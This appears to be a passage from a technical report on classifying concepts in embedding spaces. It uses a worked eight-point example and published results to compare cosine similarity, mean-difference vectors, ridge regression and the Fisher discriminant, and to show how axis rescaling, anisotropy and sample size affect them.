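In the eight-point example, the second number represents the concept and the first is irrelevant but varies widely. Suppose a new item A = (−1, 2) has the concept and another, B = (5, 1), lacks it. The positive centroid is (2, 2). Its cosine similarity to A is 2/(√5 × √8) = 0.32, and to B it is 12/(√26 × √8) = 0.83, so ranking by cosine similarity to the centroid wrongly puts B above A.

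Ridge regression at λ = 1 classifies both A and B correctly, with scores of 0.19 and −0.08. The ridge score's use of length doesn't explain this, because cosine similarity to the ridge vector (0.111, 0.944) ignores length and still scores A above B, at 0.84 and 0.31.

Adding the negatives is not enough either. Their centroid is (1, 1), so the mean difference is also (1, 1), which points the same way as the positive centroid and gives the same cosines. Subtracting each item's cosine to the negative centroid from its cosine to the positive one gives zero for every item. Assigning each item to the nearer centroid by ordinary distance also fails, because A is closer to the negative centroid (2.24) than to the positive one (3), and B is closer to the positive centroid (3.16) than to the negative one (4).

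The mean difference scores A too low because it gives the two axes equal weight, although examples with the same label vary four times as much along the first axis as along the second. A's low first number lowers its score more than its high second number raises it, even though low first numbers are common in both classes.

### Deriving the direction

Write Δμ for the mean difference and S_W for the within-class scatter. To compute S_W, subtract from each example the centroid of its own class, multiply the resulting vector by its transpose, and add up the results over all examples. It is the within-class covariance before dividing by the number of examples. The total scatter XᵀX uses deviations from the overall average instead, and splits into two parts:

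XᵀX = S_W + c ΔμΔμᵀ, with c = n₊n₋/n

The second part is a rank-one matrix, meaning it acts only along the direction of Δμ. For the eight points, S_W has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c = 4 × 4/8 = 2. Adding 2 to every entry of S_W gives the 18, 3 and 2 found before.

The other ingredient of the ridge solution, Xᵀy, is also a multiple of the mean difference. The positive centroid lies (n₋/n)Δμ from the overall average, and the negative centroid lies (n₊/n)Δμ from it on the other side, so Xᵀy = 2cΔμ. The ridge equations become

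(S_W + λI + c ΔμΔμᵀ)w = 2cΔμ

Now ΔμΔμᵀw is just Δμ multiplied by a number, Δμ·w. Moving that term to the right-hand side leaves only multiples of Δμ there, so w must be proportional to (S_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after adding a rank-one term, supplies the constant:

w = [2c/(1 + cq)] (S_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, with q = Δμᵀ(S_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

For the eight points at λ = 1, (S_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ is (1/17, 1/2), or (0.059, 0.5). With q = 0.559, the constant is 1.889, and multiplying the vector by it recovers w = (0.111, 0.944). The constant is always positive, so it can change the vector's length but not its direction.

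Treder gives this derivation and shows that using labels other than +1 and −1 keeps w on the same line. Class sizes affect the direction only through S_W. With three copies of each negative, S_W doubles to 32 and 2, so a penalty of 1 is half as large relative to S_W, which is why the second axis had 11 times the weight of the first, up from 8.5. *Regularized Discriminant Analysis, Ridge Regression and Beyond* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2010) proves a corresponding equivalence for any number of classes. *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026) uses the two-class result to explain a detector of AI-generated images. The detector is a ridge regression on frozen embeddings, and its weights amount to a mean difference corrected for covariance.

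### From the mean difference to the Fisher discriminant

When the penalty strength λ is very large, S_W has little effect compared with λI, and w points along Δμ. As λ falls to zero, w turns towards S_W⁻¹Δμ, provided that S_W has an inverse. This direction is the Fisher discriminant, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936. It maximizes the variance of the scores between the classes relative to the variance within them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that no other score has a higher AUROC if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

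For values of λ in between, ridge regression multiplies the mean difference along each principal direction of S_W by λ/(e + λ), where e is the within-class scatter along that direction, up to a constant shared by all directions. For the eight points at λ = 1, this keeps 6% of the mean difference along the first axis and 50% along the second. At λ = 100 it keeps 86% and 99%, so the result is nearly the mean difference itself. Ridge regression shrinks the directions with the most scatter most relative to the mean difference, but relative to least squares it shrinks those with the least scatter most.

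The order of A and B flips at λ = 2. A scores higher than B when −w₁ + 2w₂ > 5w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > 6w₁. The ratio w₂/w₁ is (16 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is above 6 when λ is below 2 and below 6 when λ is above 2.

| λ | w₂/w₁ | Angle between w and Δμ | Score of A | Score of B | AUROC on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | 16 | 41° | 0.44 | −0.36 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 38° | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.94 |
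| 2 | 6 | 36° | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 22° | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 4° | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Mean difference | 1 | 0° | −2 | 3 | 0.66 |

The scores in the last row use w = (1, 1) and a cut-off at the midpoint, so they are on a different scale. The AUROC column assumes that new items in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread as the eight examples, and that the classes really differ only on the second axis, by 1. Under these assumptions, ranking quality declines gradually. λ = 2 is special only for A and B, which lie far apart on the irrelevant axis.

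Jung (2016) describes this continuum in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*. He chooses the direction that maximises the between-class variance of the scores multiplied by a power of their total variance, and shows that varying the power produces the ridge directions. The continuum also extends past the mean difference, to the direction in which the examples vary most regardless of their labels. For the eight points, that direction lies only 7.5° from the irrelevant axis. When Jung chose the power by cross-validation on real data, the best value was never at either end. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) studies the ridge weights under the name regularised discriminant analysis and traces them to work from the 1980s.

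Other classifiers behave similarly under a heavy penalty. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that a classifier based on class means is the solution of a heavily penalised support vector machine. Carmichael and Marron prove that with equal class sizes, the support vector machine's direction is exactly the mean difference once the penalty passes a threshold that depends on how far apart the examples are. With unequal sizes, the direction stays close to the mean difference, but the offset tends to infinity and the classifier puts everything in the larger class.

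### When the correction makes a difference

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant point in the same direction if examples vary equally in all directions within each class. Equal variation isn't necessary, however. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two coincide exactly when Δμ is an eigenvector of S_W, that is, when it lies along one of the principal directions of within-class variation. The eight-point example needs the correction because a chance difference between the class averages on the first axis tilts Δμ towards that axis, along which examples vary widely. Without that difference, Δμ would be (0, 1), and even the mean difference would rank A above B.

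The same work shows that the cosine between the two vectors is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest eigenvalue of S_W divided by the smallest. For the eight points κ is 16, so this bound is only 0.06, while the actual cosine is 0.75. The classical Kantorovich inequality gives a tighter bound, 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.47 here. Both bounds also apply to the ridge vector if λ is added to each eigenvalue. Once λ reaches the largest eigenvalue, κ is at most 2 and the ridge vector lies within 20° of the mean difference, so the ridge fit does little more than subtract the centroids.

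Sadeghi and Becker computed directions across the whole family from the activations of three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive, on examples not used to compute the directions. The mean difference had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89, depending on the model and concept, while directions near the best penalty had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 in all six cases. These are only two concepts, but the gap is about as large as in the eight-point example, and here too the mean difference already used negative examples. For steering a model's behaviour, however, directions closer to the mean difference worked better.

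The best λ was close to τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. τ is a more useful guide than a fixed number because it was about 0.01 in the Llama model and in the thousands in the Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker use the within-class covariance, which divides by n − 2, so the matching penalty in this report's formula is (n − 2)τ. For the eight points, that rule gives λ = 8.5, which is large enough that the score ranks A and B wrongly, because with only two dimensions the variance along the wide axis accounts for nearly all of τ. In a model with thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than that, most directions show no within-class variation, so τ is well below the variance in the widest directions and the penalty leaves the correction there largely intact.

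### Fewer examples than dimensions

S_W has no inverse when there are too few examples. Eight examples in two classes vary around their centroids in at most six directions, so at least 762 of the 768 dimensions have no within-class variation. Ridge regression keeps the mean difference in full in those dimensions and shrinks it only in the others.

As λ falls towards zero, the part of Δμ in those six directions disappears. Only the part perpendicular to all the within-class variation remains, as both Jung and Sadeghi and Becker show. Statisticians call this the maximal data piling direction, because it gives all the positives one score and all the negatives another, with the largest possible distance between the two.

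This limit differs from another extension of the Fisher discriminant, which replaces the missing inverse of S_W with its pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse inverts the matrix in the directions where it is non-zero and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the positives are (2, 1) and (0, 1) and the only negative is (0, 0). The positives differ from each other only on the first axis, and Δμ = (1, 1). Ridge regression with a tiny λ gives a direction close to (0, 1), which separates the classes perfectly, with both positives at 1 and the negative at 0. The pseudoinverse discards that direction because S_W is zero along it, and gives (1, 0), along which one positive is at 2 and the other is tied with the negative.

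Jung compared the two approaches in simulations with 50 training examples per class and 800 dimensions, of which 10 differed between the classes. When the coordinates were independent, the pseudoinverse version misclassified 39.8% of new items, and a classifier using the continuum direction chosen by cross-validation misclassified 24.9%. When every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0.5, the error rates fell to 19.8% and 0.5%. A third method, which selects the most informative coordinates but ignores correlations, had an error rate of 9.8% in the independent case and 50.2%, no better than guessing, in the correlated one. Correcting for within-class variation therefore helps most when the coordinates are correlated, and ignoring correlations can work better when there are none.

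When there are more dimensions than training examples, perfect separation of those examples is weak evidence of a good classifier. *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* (2022) notes that it occurs for any such data, so it would occur even with random labels. The paper also helps explain why the best ridge penalty λ can be negative. The wide directions in a small sample only approximate the true ones, so a vector perpendicular to the sample's wide directions can still lean towards the true ones. A negative penalty can cancel some of that lean by pushing w slightly past perpendicular.

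### The same result as a vote among examples

The dual form of ridge regression scores an item by its similarity to each example, weighted by α = (K + λI)⁻¹(y − ȳ). If λ is much larger than the eigenvalues of K, these weights are close to (y − ȳ)/λ. When the classes are the same size, all examples then have weights of nearly equal magnitude, positive for positive examples and negative for negative ones. When the classes differ in size, the total weight of each class still has the same magnitude. For the eight points, the positive examples have weights between 0.0090 and 0.0103 at λ = 100, but between 0 and 0.944 at λ = 1.

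With equal votes, an item's score depends on its average similarity to the positives minus its average similarity to the negatives, which is the mean difference again. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes the closely related rule of comparing an item's distances to the two class means, commonly called the Parzen window classifier. Schnoor and colleagues make the same approximation for concept vectors and conclude that with equal classes and a large λ, ridge regression gives nearly the same vector as FastCAV and PatternCAV, which uses the mean difference directly. Choosing either method for speed is in effect choosing ridge regression with a very heavy penalty.

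A small λ reduces the combined weight of repeated examples relative to the others. Suppose there is no centring and the examples have orthogonal unit-length embeddings, except that one complaint appears three times. Each copy gets a weight of 1/(3 + λ), for a total of 3/(3 + λ), while a complaint that appears once gets 1/(1 + λ). The repeated complaint therefore counts 2.9 times as much as a single one at λ = 100, 1.5 times as much at λ = 1, and only 1.06 times as much at λ = 0.1. This is useful if a user has collected ten messages about the same late delivery and one about a rude employee, because a centroid would mostly represent late deliveries.

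Every example can also keep an equal vote if the correction lies entirely in the similarity measure. Treder shows that the matrix that turns labels into ridge scores is a table of similarities between examples, computed after a transformation that shrinks the directions in which the data vary most. Apart from a constant, the ridge score is then the sum of these similarities, weighted +1 for each positive example and −1 for each negative one.

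McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, describe a similar least-squares score as using the training set to "calibrate" similarities. They compared it with cosine similarity to class centroids on 200 classes of images, using embeddings from a frozen vision model. The least-squares score raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%. The centroids of different classes were highly correlated, so an image resembled many of them at once, and they attribute the gain to the least-squares score removing most of that correlation. Fitting each class against the other 199 both adds negative examples and corrects for how the embeddings vary, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

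## When does cosine similarity mislead?

Cosine similarity depends on the scale of each axis in the embedding space, and some training methods leave those scales undetermined. It also ranks items poorly when a few directions account for much of the variation among embeddings. Ridge regression is less sensitive to both problems but is still affected by them.

### Rescaling the axes of a factorisation model

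*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorisation, a method recommender systems use to suggest items such as films. The model gives each user and item an embedding, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

Let X be a table of which users chose which items, with one row per user. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user embeddings and the rows of B are the item embeddings. One common way to train it is to minimise

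‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a matrix. A and B appear only through their product. Take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. The product is then

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

so every prediction stays the same, and so does the value that training minimises. The dot products between items, however, change from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ, and the cosines change with them. Nothing in the training objective favours one D over another.

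Suppose two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the embedding (2, 1). The user's scores for the items, computed as dot products, are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' first number by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 leaves the scores unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8. Dividing the items' first number by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 also leaves the scores unchanged but lowers the cosine to −0.8. The items can therefore look similar, unrelated or opposite by cosine similarity when the recommender's scores are the same.

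Steck and colleagues also found that if the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, some choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero. The recommendations are still fine, because all the item embeddings then have length 1, so a user's cosines rank the items in the same order as the dot products.

A second common objective avoids this problem by penalising the user and item embeddings separately, with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²). Rescaling changes this penalty, so the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that a unique cosine isn't necessarily a good measure of meaning. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and plotted the item cosines for three reasonable rescalings of the first model and for the second model. The patterns differed greatly, though the comparison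 was only by eye. The researchers expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models.

### Training on unit-length vectors

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training requires every item embedding to have length 1, rescaling the axes changes some of the lengths and so breaks that requirement. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling D has already affected their directions.

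Bouhsine's proof overlooks a special case. If the two items above are first scaled to length 1, multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 preserves their lengths but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. A model with thousands of varied items is very unlikely to allow such a rescaling, so the conclusion holds in practice.

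*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) reaches a similar result for models that encode two kinds of input separately, such as queries and documents. If the model scores pairs by plain dot product, multiplying one encoder's output by any invertible matrix and the other's by the inverse transpose changes no score. If the model scales both outputs to length 1 before scoring, only rotations leave every score unchanged. In the paper's experiments, a single rotation related independently trained versions of the image-and-text model CLIP.

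| Where the embeddings come from | Can the axes be rescaled without changing the predictions? |
|---|---|
| Factorisation with a penalty on the product ABᵀ | Yes |
| Factorisation with separate penalties | No |
| Query and document encoders trained on plain dot products | Yes, unless another part of training fixes the scales |
| CLIP, the image model SimCLR and sentence-transformers (a family of text encoders), which use unit-length vectors in training | No |
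| Activations inside a network | Often, if the next layer's weights change to match |

Most current text embedding models fall in the fourth row, so the 2024 argument doesn't apply to them. It does apply to many concept classifiers fitted on activations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) considers a layer whose activations h are multiplied by a matrix W in the next step. Replacing h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, gives the same output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same freedom at the end of a language model, where the probability of each next word depends on the dot product of the context's vector and the word's vector.

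Cain made such changes by hand in two small trained networks. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the cosine between two images' activations moved by 0.13 on average, and about one or two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were replaced (an average Jaccard similarity of 72%). In the other network, an image classifier, the cosines moved by only 0.05, but the neighbours changed about as much. All predictions stayed the same in both networks. The predictions therefore don't determine the cosines, though ordinary training may still tend to settle on useful scales.

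### Embeddings crowded around a common direction

Even uniquely determined cosines can be hard to interpret. In many models the embeddings cluster around a common direction, a property called anisotropy, so unrelated items have high cosines. *The False Resonance* (2026) reports an extreme case in emotion2vec, a model that embeds the emotion in speech, where randomly paired recordings had cosines between 0.92 and 0.98.

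*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) describes each text embedding as the sum of a part specific to the text and a mean vector μ that all texts share. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine between two randomly chosen texts is ‖μ‖². The length of μ was 0.85 in one E5 model, which implies an average cosine of 0.72, and 0.19 in the small model MiniLM, which implies 0.04.

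Centring subtracts μ from both embeddings before taking the cosine:

centred cosine = (x − μ)·(y − μ) / (‖x − μ‖ ‖y − μ‖)

Centring brings the cosines of unrelated texts down towards zero, but it does little for rankings, since a shared vector raises most cosines by similar amounts. In tests on five models, it improved the average benchmark score by 0.03 to 0.59 percentage points. Ren and colleagues found that removing each embedding's component along the mean embedding μ worked about as well or slightly better. Removing this component clearly improved classification in 29 of 38 models and clearly harmed it in none. They deliberately included models with a large μ, so a typical model would probably gain less.

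In the eight-point example, cosine similarity still ranks new item B, which lacks the concept, above new item A, which has it, even after centring. When the overall average, (1.5, 1.5), is subtracted from everything, the cosine to the positive centroid is −0.55 for A and 0.60 for B. The order is still wrong because centring doesn't reduce the wide spread along the irrelevant axis.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested how much this second kind of crowding matters. The study compared 19 similarity measures, none of which involves fitting, on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Some datasets had human similarity ratings, and others had labels for paraphrase or for whether one sentence implies the other. Parupudi scored each measure by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the measure ranks the pairs in the same order as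 the ratings or labels.

An encoder counted as crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and as well-spread otherwise. On the ten well-spread encoders, cosine had an average correlation of 0.602, and the best alternative added only 0.001. On the nine crowded encoders, cosine averaged 0.324, and the best alternative added 0.055. The measures that did best limit the influence of large coordinates, for instance by comparing the order of the coordinates instead of their values. The gain over cosine had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate, or 0.91 without GPT-2, the most extreme encoder. In GPT-2, an early language model, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and random pairs had an average cosine of 0.996.

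A high average cosine between random pairs is a less reliable warning sign than a coordinate that holds a large share of the variance. The average was 0.70 in E5-large and 0.47 in the language model Mistral-7B, yet cosine was hard to beat in E5-large and easier to beat in Mistral. The largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance in E5-large, compared with 3.2% in Mistral. Training with a cosine objective usually spreads embeddings well, but those of E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral trained this way, were still crowded.

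To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, so those directions contained useful information there. This is fairly strong evidence that the dominant directions lower cosine's correlation on the crowded encoders, although removing them also removes anything else they encode.

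Crowding can also make cosine similarity depend on irrelevant features such as length. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), the ratio of two code samples' lengths accounted for 72% of the variance in the cosine between their averaged activations in CodeLlama-7B. In Mistral-7B, the figure for English sentences and their translations was 23% for French and 33% for German.

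Whitening, a more thorough remedy, rotates and rescales the space so that embeddings vary equally in every direction. The rescaling argument then no longer applies, because any invertible linear change of the original axes only rotates the whitened embeddings, which leaves their cosines unchanged. But when Ren and colleagues tried whitening on five models, it lowered every model's average score, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Like standardising, it can amplify noise. Fixing the axes by a rule makes the cosines well defined, but the resulting axes may suit the task badly.

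### Which changes of axes ridge regression survives

A shared mean vector has no effect on ridge scores, because the fit subtracts the average embedding.

Suppose every embedding x is replaced by Mx, where M is an invertible matrix. The weights v = (M⁻¹)ᵀw give the new embeddings the same scores that w gave the old ones, since v·Mx = w·x. Least squares without a penalty therefore makes the same predictions before and after the change. Ridge regression also penalizes the length of the weight vector, and v is generally longer or shorter than w. All weight vectors keep their length only if M is a rotation or reflection, so any other M can change the ridge fit.

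| Change to every embedding | Cosine similarity | Ridge regression with λ fixed | Least squares without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying by one number | Same | Different, unless λ is multiplied by its square | Same |
| Adding one vector | Different | Same | Same |
| Any other invertible linear change, such as rescaling one axis | Different | Different | Same |

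The last column assumes enough examples to determine the weights. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest, which again depends on the axes. Setting λ close to zero therefore doesn't remove this dependence for a user with only a handful of examples.

Dividing the first axis of the eight-point example by 4 shows the effect of rescaling. The positives become (1, 2), (0, 2), (0.5, 2.5) and (0.5, 1.5), with their centroid at (0.5, 2). A moves from (−1, 2) to (−0.25, 2), and B from (5, 1) to (1.25, 1). Their cosines to the centroid are now

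A: (−0.125 + 4) / (2.016 × 2.062) = 0.93

B: (0.625 + 2) / (1.601 × 2.062) = 0.80

so A ranks above B, as it should. No labels or embeddings have gained any information. The irrelevant axis has merely stopped dominating the angles.

After this rescaling, examples with the same label vary equally along both axes, and the within-class scatter S_W is the identity matrix. The ridge direction (S_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ is then Δμ/(1 + λ), which points along the mean difference (0.25, 1) for every λ, so the penalty affects only the length of w. In the original coordinates, this direction gives the second axis 16 times the weight of the first, as the Fisher discriminant does. No value of λ can now put B ahead of A, whereas any λ above 2 did before the rescaling.

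| First axis | Cosine of A | Cosine of B | Ridge score of A (λ = 1) | Ridge score of B (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 4 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| Unchanged | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Multiplied by 4 | −0.76 | 0.98 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

Cosine similarity goes from right to badly wrong as the first axis grows, while ridge regression at λ = 1 classifies both items correctly throughout. A heavy penalty would weaken ridge regression's correction for wide axes, so the classifier would depend on the axes about as much as the mean difference does.

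### When plain cosine is adequate

Cosine similarity is adequate for ranking items by overall similarity if the encoder was trained on cosines of unit-length vectors and the variance of its embeddings is spread well across coordinates. A user can check the spread without labels by embedding a few thousand texts and computing each coordinate's share of the total variance. Parupudi's 1% boundary is a rough guide because it comes from only 19 encoders.

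A fixed cosine threshold can mislead because encoders score similarity on different scales. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six common text encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs. The encoders ranked the pairs almost equally well, with Spearman correlations to human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86. But the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tacheny then used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit an increasing curve for each encoder that converts cosines to the human scale. Before the conversion, people had rated between 29% and 73% of the pairs scoring at least 0.8 that high, depending on the encoder. Afterward, the range was 79% to 86%. An increasing curve can't improve the ranking, so the errors came mostly from the encoders' scales. Ridge regression sets its own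 cut-off from the labels, so it doesn't depend on what a cosine of 0.8 means in a particular model.

Cosine is also a poor choice for a concept that contributes little to overall similarity. In *Axis-LoRA*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) changed only the date in short descriptions of personal events. In three text encoders, this moved the embedding by 1 to 3% of the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two different descriptions. When a query gave only a date, cosine ranked the right event in the top ten 4 to 7% of the time. A small neural network trained on the frozen embeddings raised this to between 15 and 18%, which is still low.

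Fitting weights can't always make up for what an encoder represents badly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether 24 embedding models place physical quantities such as "2 meters" and "7 meters" at sensible distances. Cosine similarity often reflected spelling, placing 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. They then reweighted the coordinates by fitting a ridge regression on the absolute difference between the two embeddings at each coordinate. Agreement with the true distances (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation) rose only from 0.33 to 0.36 on average, and it fell in five models.

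## How many examples are needed?

A few dozen examples are often enough for a usable classifier, though the number varies widely between concepts. Ridge regression has to learn from the examples which variation to discount before it can improve on the mean difference. With one positive and one negative example, the two methods give the same direction.

### One positive and one negative

Let p be the embedding of the positive example and q the embedding of the negative. Each class then has only one member, so nothing varies within a class and S_W is zero. The ridge solution reduces to

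w = 2(p − q) / (2λ + ‖p − q‖²)

λ affects only this vector's length, not its direction, so ridge regression ranks items exactly as the mean difference does at every λ.

The eight-point example contains 16 possible pairs of a positive and a negative. Assume, as before, that new items have the same spread as the eight examples and that the classes really differ only on the second axis. Classifiers fitted to one pair then have an average AUROC of 0.62, ranging from 0.50 to 0.78. The worst pair is (2, 1.5) and (1, 1.5), because the two points have the same value on the concept axis and their difference contains no information about the concept. With all eight examples, the AUROC is 0.66 for the mean difference and 0.94 for ridge regression at λ = 1.

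### What a few more examples reveal

Once a class has two examples, the difference between them shows some variation that the concept doesn't explain. Ridge regression can discount irrelevant variation only if it appears in such differences between examples.

Two sets of four points from the eight-point example show how much ridge regression depends on which examples it is fitted to. The first set has positives (4, 2) and (0, 2) and negatives (3, 1) and (−1, 1). The second has positives (2, 2.5) and (2, 1.5) and negatives (1, 1.5) and (1, 0.5). In both sets the mean difference is (1, 1), which has an AUROC of 0.66. In the first set, examples with the same label differ only on the first axis, which is irrelevant to the concept, so ridge regression at λ = 1 gives the second axis 17 times as much weight and reaches an AUROC of 0.95. In the second set they differ only on the second axis, which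 carries the concept. Ridge regression then gives that axis less weight than the first, and its AUROC falls to 0.59, below that of the mean difference.

### Borrowing the variation from unlabelled data

A user with few labels usually has thousands of unlabelled items, which show far more of the irrelevant variation. Let C be the covariance of the embeddings in such a pool. The user can replace the within-class scatter in the ridge direction with C and compute

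w = (C + λI)⁻¹Δμ

taking only the mean difference Δμ from the labelled examples. This works because C is almost the matrix the user wants. If a share π of the pool shows the concept, and both classes vary in the same way, then

C = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance and δ is the true difference between the class averages. As with the total scatter XᵀX, the second term doesn't affect the direction, so C⁻¹δ points the same way as Σ_W⁻¹δ. The match is no longer exact when a handful of examples supply a rough estimate of δ. For a rare concept the error is small, since π(1 − π) is only 0.0099 when 1% of items show the concept.

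In the eight-point example, suppose 1% of the pool shows the concept and the pool is large enough to give C exactly. With λ = 0, the average AUROC of the 16 one-pair classifiers rises from 0.62 to 0.90 with no extra labels. The classifier fitted on the pair that doesn't differ on the concept axis stays at 0.50.

The method still needs a penalty because inverting C, like whitening, can amplify noise. A more cautious version uses only the diagonal of C, standardising each coordinate by its spread in the pool. Either way, the user can compute C once and reuse it for every concept.

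### Examples per dimension

Examples differ by chance in every direction in which embeddings vary, and only one of these is the concept direction. The fitted vector therefore has a component of length α along the true concept direction and a perpendicular component of length σ that depends on which examples were used. Its cosine similarity to the true direction is α/√(α² + σ²).

Suppose another user fits a vector to a fresh set of examples. In a space with many dimensions, the perpendicular parts of the two vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so they add almost nothing to the dot product, which is about α². Both vectors have squared length α² + σ². Gao and colleagues therefore give the cosine between two independently fitted directions as approximately

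α² / (α² + σ²)

For the mean difference, α and σ are easy to work out. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers, each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the class averages lie 3 apart. With n examples split equally between the two classes, each coordinate of the mean difference has an error variance of 4/n. Summing over the 768 coordinates gives a σ² of about 3,072/n, while α stays at about 3.

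| Examples in total | Cosine between two independent fits | Cosine to the true direction | AUROC on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 800 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 8,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Doubling both the examples and the dimensions leaves σ unchanged, so accuracy depends on the number of examples per dimension. A classifier becomes useful long before its direction stops varying with the choice of examples. With 80 examples, the AUROC is 0.82, but two users with different examples would get vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.19.

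The embeddings vary equally along every direction here, so the mean difference is the best direction to use, and a small λ only makes ridge regression adjust for chance patterns in the examples. When embeddings vary more along some directions than others, lowering λ removes more of the irrelevant variation but also fits more of these chance patterns. The best λ makes α/σ largest after allowing for the spread along each direction, and the user finds it on held-out examples.

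Gao and colleagues calculate α and σ for ridge logistic regression, which stands in for ridge regression here, as the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together at a fixed ratio. Accuracy then depends on the fit only through α/σ and can rise and then fall as λ increases. They also assume equal variation in every direction, which leaves out the main reason for preferring ridge regression to the mean difference.

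They checked the theory on activations from two language models, using three datasets and two layers of each model. In each of these 12 settings, they fitted probes to six different fractions of the training data and compared the probes' accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median rank correlation was 0.86. This is weaker support than it seems because they reported results for the λ that gave the best correlation in each setting. The number of dimensions was also fixed within a setting, so the test can't separate the effect of examples per dimension from that of the number of examples.

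### Why eight examples can work in 4,096 dimensions

Real embeddings don't vary equally in all directions, so they probably need fewer examples than the table indicates. If only ten of the 768 coordinates varied, eight examples would be enough for an AUROC of about 0.96.

In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) found this kind of concentration in Llama 2 7B, a language model whose final activations have 4,096 numbers. When they gave the model each text with a question about it, such as whether a tweet is ironic, ten directions held 63% of the variance in the median dataset. Without the question, ten directions held 39%, and probes were usually less accurate. Adding the question apparently moves the relevant differences into the few directions that vary most, which a ridge penalty shrinks least.

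They also calculated how often a single coordinate separates the classes by chance. With m examples in each class, a coordinate unrelated to the concept separates them perfectly with probability 2(m!)²/(2m)!. For m = 4 that is 1 in 35, so about 117 of 4,096 unrelated coordinates would separate all eight examples. A method that picked the best coordinate would usually pick one of these. The ridge penalty instead spreads the weight over many coordinates, which works well when they are strongly correlated, because their errors partly cancel.

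The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide when comparing models. With 100 training examples, probes on Llama's 4,096 dimensions averaged 80% accuracy over 17 tasks, while probes on the 1,024 dimensions of the embedding model bge-large averaged 73%.

### How quickly the direction settles

For the mean difference, σ² is inversely proportional to the number of examples. With n matched pairs, the cosine between two independent fits is therefore about 1/(1 + c/n), where c is the total variance of a single pair's difference divided by the squared length of the average difference. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) fits this curve to language-model activations. Each pair has one sentence that expresses a concept, such as urgency or sarcasm, and a matched sentence that doesn't.

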